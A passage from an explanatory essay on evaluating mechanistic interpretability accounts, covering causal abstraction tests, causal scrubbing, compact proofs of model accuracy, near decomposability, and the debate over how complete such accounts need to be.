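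When the steps produce quantities instead of right or wrong answers, the direction of the errors matters too. If each of ten steps multiplies a signal and every description overstates the multiplier by 5 per cent, the final estimate is 63 per cent too high. If five descriptions overstate it by 5 per cent and five understate it by 5 per cent, the estimate is only about 1 per cent too low.

### Replacing one step or everything up to it

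Palumbo and colleagues treat an account as a program with the same number of steps as the network. The researcher must supply a way to translate the activations at each step into the program's symbols, and a way to translate symbols back into activations. The program then has to pass four tests, which they call axioms:

| | Compare the internal state at this step | Compare the network's final output |
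|---|---|---|
| Replace this step only | Does the program turn the network's real state into the right next state? | Does the output stay the same? |
| Replace everything up to this step | Does the program, starting from the original input, reach the right state? | Does the output stay the same? |

The tests in the first row examine one claim at a time. Those in the second row examine how the claims combine, and earlier studies often left these tests out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability. Researchers who use causal abstraction usually compare only final outputs.

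Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem. Each input was a formula like "(x or y) and (not x or z)", but with ten clauses and up to five variables. The task was to determine whether any choice of true and false values would make the whole formula true, and the network was right 99.76 per cent of the time. According to their account, the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer compute whether particular choices of values make the formula true, and the network outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active enough.

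They also repeated the tests after deliberately damaging the account, by making its first step replace 1 per cent of clauses at random. The figures are upper limits on the share of formulas for which the account gave the wrong state (at 95 per cent confidence):

| Step | This step alone | Everything up to this step | Everything up to this step, damaged account |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of clauses | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 9.6% |
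| Activity of the 34 neurons | 18.2% | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| Final answer | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

The undamaged account was wrong about at least one neuron for up to 18 per cent of formulas, but it gave the wrong answer for only 1.3 per cent. The last step depends only on whether any neuron is active, so many mistakes about individual neurons did not change the answer. The sum of the separate steps' errors would have allowed for wrong answers on nearly 19 per cent of formulas. The separate tests of the later steps used the network's real activations, so damaging the first step did not affect them, and only the cumulative tests showed how far the damage spread.

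A simpler description of the neurons was wrong about their activity for 31 per cent of formulas instead of 18, yet wrong about the final answer for only 0.3 per cent instead of 1.3. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires matching intermediate steps as well. The simpler description is better by the first standard but worse by the second. So a researcher cannot assume that an account which predicts the whole model well makes accurate claims about the model's parts.

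The parts also have to fit together. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but when they translated "active" back into an activation, they had to use 2. With 0.5, the final answer changed for about a quarter of formulas. The claim that any active neuron is enough for a "yes" is only approximately true, because in the real network several moderately active neurons often produce a "yes" together.

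Some published accounts leave out details needed to connect their parts. Palumbo and colleagues sketched how to test the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects but did not run the full test. Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit, had not said how the model combines the outputs of several heads with the same job, or exactly what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. A description such as "signals which name to avoid" can be true of a head but too vague to connect to the next description.

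Whether an account passes may also depend on when two intermediate values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier account of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They found no mismatches when they treated values as equal if swapping them would not change the output. When they compared values rounded to one decimal place, the second step of the account essentially never matched the network. The account therefore explained the network's answers but did not fully describe the values it computes.

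### Causal scrubbing

A researcher can also test a whole account without replacing any of the network's parts. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method in which the network still does all the calculations, but the researcher can swap in activations from many different inputs wherever the account implies that this will make no difference.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and answers whether the first or the second is above 3. According to the account, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 0, 7), the answer is "yes". Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and might choose these replacements:

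| Part | What the replacement must preserve | A suitable input |
|---|---|---|
| D | The answer "yes" | (1, 9, 2) |
| A | As in (1, 9, 2), the first number is not above 3 | (2, 6, 8) |
| B | As in (1, 9, 2), the second number is above 3 | (4, 7, 1) |
| C | Nothing | Any |

The network then calculates D from the activations of A, B and C on these unrelated inputs. If the account is right, the output should still be "yes". The researcher repeats this with many random choices and measures how much worse the network becomes at its task.

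The researchers tried the method on a small network that decides whether a series of brackets is balanced. Their general claim was that three attention heads supply the important information. Two of them check that the series starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. They also made a more detailed claim about how the first two heads get their information, and another about the third head. On a scale where 100 per cent is the network's normal performance and 0 is its performance when they shuffled the right answers, the results were:

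| Claims tested | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| General claim and details of the first two heads | 88% |
| General claim and details of the third head | 84% |
| All three claims | 72% |

The separate losses were 12 and 16 points, and the combined loss was 28. Both separate losses already include any loss due to the general claim, so the errors added up at least fully when the researchers combined the claims. Unlike in the network for logic problems, no later step absorbed them.

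The researchers also used the method to show that a familiar description of induction heads was incomplete. In a two-layer language model, the simple account, that the heads match one token and copy the next, preserved only 35 per cent of the model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. When they revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and use more information from the first layer, the figure rose to 86 per cent. The simple account is a reasonable summary of what the heads do with a repeated sequence, but it leaves out much of what the model needs to do well on real text.

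If the account were right, the exchanges would not have hurt performance, so a large fall in performance is good evidence that the account is wrong somewhere. The fall does not show which claim is mistaken, as Duhem would have expected, but a researcher can narrow it down by testing fewer claims at a time.

A high score does not prove that an account is correct. Like other tests on a fixed set of data, the method cannot separate two properties that always occur together in that data. It may also fail to distinguish two algorithms that produce the same results. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that compares two positive numbers, x and y, by first calculating 1/x and 1/y. An account in which the network compares x and y directly would get a perfect score.

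An incomplete account can even score too well. Suppose an account of GPT-2 omits the heads that lower the right name's score. Causal scrubbing replaces those heads' activations with ones from unrelated sentences, so they no longer lower that score. The resulting improvement can hide the damage from a mistake elsewhere in the account. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add detail wherever it would change the account's score most, which should expose the omission.

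Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy ones. The team soon stopped working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that accounts of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test. The two assessments are compatible because Shlegeris was talking about larger models.

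### Claims that nothing else matters

A researcher can support the claim "this neuron detects curves" without looking at the rest of the network. But to support an exclusivity claim, such as "nothing else in the network detects curves," the researcher has to check every other part that might detect them.

Any account of how a model performs a task claims, if only by omission, that some parts of the model play no role in the task. Causal scrubbing makes these claims explicit, because it treats every part the account does not mention as irrelevant and replaces its activations with activations from other inputs.

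However, a test can cover the rest of the model without interpreting it. Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside their circuit at once, without knowing what most of them did. This kind of test can show that the other parts are not needed while the circuit is working. To find out whether those parts could perform the task alone, a researcher has to remove the circuit and test what remains, as Shi and colleagues did.

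A claim that the model contains no other mechanism may also need to cover untested inputs. Palumbo and colleagues found that their account gave the correct list of clauses for all 80,000 formulas in their test set. This is enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it gives a wrong list for fewer than one formula in about 27,000. But if some other mechanism operated on one input in a million, a random sample of 80,000 would have only an 8 per cent chance of including such an input. Ruling out that mechanism requires an argument that covers every possible input.

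### Proofs about a whole model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built such arguments from accounts of small networks. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. According to the account, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network then copies the number that receives the most attention.

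Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A shorter proof has to use the account to deal with many inputs at once. Wherever the account does not explain what a part contributes, the proof assumes that the part makes the worst contribution it could. Gross and colleagues describe this as an ablation in which the replacement values are as harmful as possible. The result is an accuracy that the network is certain to reach:

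| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Calculations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole account | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the whole account, but combine worst cases more crudely | 34.9% | 2 million |

Every row covers the same networks, so a lower guarantee does not mean lower accuracy. A guarantee of 70 per cent means that the account and the calculations used in the proof are enough to show an accuracy of at least 70 per cent. Any accuracy above that depends on details that the proof replaces with worst cases.

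The difference between the last two rows comes from how each proof combines statements about separate parts. Suppose one part does the most harm when the largest number is 10, and another when it is 60. If the proof simply adds the two worst cases, it allows for an impossible input whose largest number is both 10 and 60. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this by separating out the portion of each contribution that depends on the shared number. The statements about the two parts were correct in both proofs, but the cruder proof left out how the parts are related.

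They could not solve the same problem for small, patternless errors. The head's preference for larger numbers comes from several matrices multiplied together, and a very simple matrix approximates the product well. When they approximated each of the original matrices separately, the errors were also small. But if the proof assumed that those errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. To show that the errors did not combine like this, they had to multiply out the matrices, which amounts to examining the parts together. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical cases.

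Proofs of this kind can still help compare accounts. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simple account more closely. The programs that Wu and colleagues wrote for their permutation networks belong to the same line of work. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this work as promising, but acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, in which superposition adds more noise.

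### Nearly separate parts

In 1962, Herbert Simon described how the parts of a system can be studied separately if the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that components affect one another strongly within each subsystem but only weakly across subsystems. His example was a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. Heat moves easily between cubicles in the same room but slowly through the walls between rooms. Over a short period, one can predict the temperatures in a room while ignoring the other rooms. Over a longer period, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

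In a neural network, the corresponding condition would be that a circuit depends only on the usual level of the activations outside it, not on the information they carry about a particular input. Researchers can test this by replacing everything outside the circuit with averages or with activations from other inputs. The twelve neurons that Yavuz studied on questions about capital cities met the condition, since the model needed only their constant signal.

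Even if every connection between two parts is weak, the connections can have a large combined effect. As with interference, many small effects mostly cancel if their signs are random, but can add up if their signs agree. In their proofs, Gross and colleagues could not rule out such agreement without doing the full calculation.

The evidence on real language models is mixed. In Yavuz's second study, the neurons' effects mostly added up, but McGrath and colleagues found a strong interaction between layers, in which some compensate for others. A model may therefore be nearly decomposable for some tasks and choices of parts but not for others.

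### Is a complete account worth pursuing?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that building an account of a model from its smallest parts will probably fail. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by measuring what each neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should start with higher-level patterns.

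They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of what a very large model does. If a paragraph could capture the behaviour of a model whose weights take up terabytes, the model could presumably have been much smaller. A short explanation is likely to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are. The compact proofs illustrate this trade-off, since their guarantees weakened as they got shorter. This argument counts against a short account of the whole model, but it does not rule out a long one that nobody reads from beginning to end, or a short account of one task.

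Their third argument is the field's record. Among other cases, they cite BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying components for one task that then worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind also reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These are good reasons to doubt that local results will soon add up to complete accounts, but weaker reasons to doubt that a local claim can be tested, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found the problem in BERT by testing single neurons.

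Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns to change the model's behaviour. They don't need to explain how each neuron contributes. However, "this pattern represents honesty" is still a claim about a direction, so they would have to rule out correlated properties and side effects on other features.

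Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also doubts that complete reverse engineering should be researchers' main aim, but he has not given up on studying a model's internal parts. His pragmatic approach is to work on real models and judge progress by measurable results, even if understanding remains partial. Shlegeris similarly recommends judging methods by their performance on practical tasks instead of by the faithfulness of their explanations. On this approach, separate claims don't have to add up to an account of the whole model, because each only has to be useful for a particular purpose.

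A claim can be useful without being accurate, as the two descriptions of the 34 neurons show. The simpler description is better for predicting the network's answers, but someone who planned to edit individual neurons would have reason to prefer the other one. So a method's success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on a task that depends on different details.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He sees this as a long-term bet that deeper understanding will still apply when models change, while methods that rely on partial understanding may stop working. A circuit is necessary only if nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour, so researchers would need to support claims of absence that a pragmatic approach can often do without. Earlier work on backup heads and rival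 circuits suggests that the first circuit they find will often not be necessary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi focus more on how to choose between explanations than on how complete they should be. They point to the dispute about permutation networks, where there was no agreed way to decide between the first two accounts. They propose comparing explanations by several virtues from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, and success with new data. An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that small changes to it would make it less accurate or more complicated.

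One of the virtues, co-explanation, applies only to several observations together. For an explanation E and observations x₁, …, xₙ, it is

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

Suppose two events each have a probability of 0.5 under two explanations. Under the first, the events are independent, so the probability of both is 0.25 and the co-explanation is log 1, or 0. Under the second, one mechanism produces both events, so they always occur together, the probability of both is 0.5 and the co-explanation is log 2. Both explanations do equally well on each event alone, so considering the events separately would give a researcher no reason to prefer either.

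By this standard, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate most work on circuits poorly, because researchers usually study one task at a time and pay little attention to parts that several tasks share. They rate sparse autoencoders somewhat higher, because the same latents have to account for all of a layer's activations. Both ratings are the two researchers' judgements against written criteria, and they did not calculate the formula for real explanations.

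Ayonrinde and Jaburi's proposal assumes that the virtues they list are signs of truth. Whether unification is such a sign depends on the network. Induction heads contribute to many tasks, so an explanation that uses them across tasks may be both simpler and more accurate than a separate explanation for each task. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some models memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts. An accurate account of such a model might be a long list of unrelated mechanisms, and a researcher who preferred a unified explanation would choose the wrong one.
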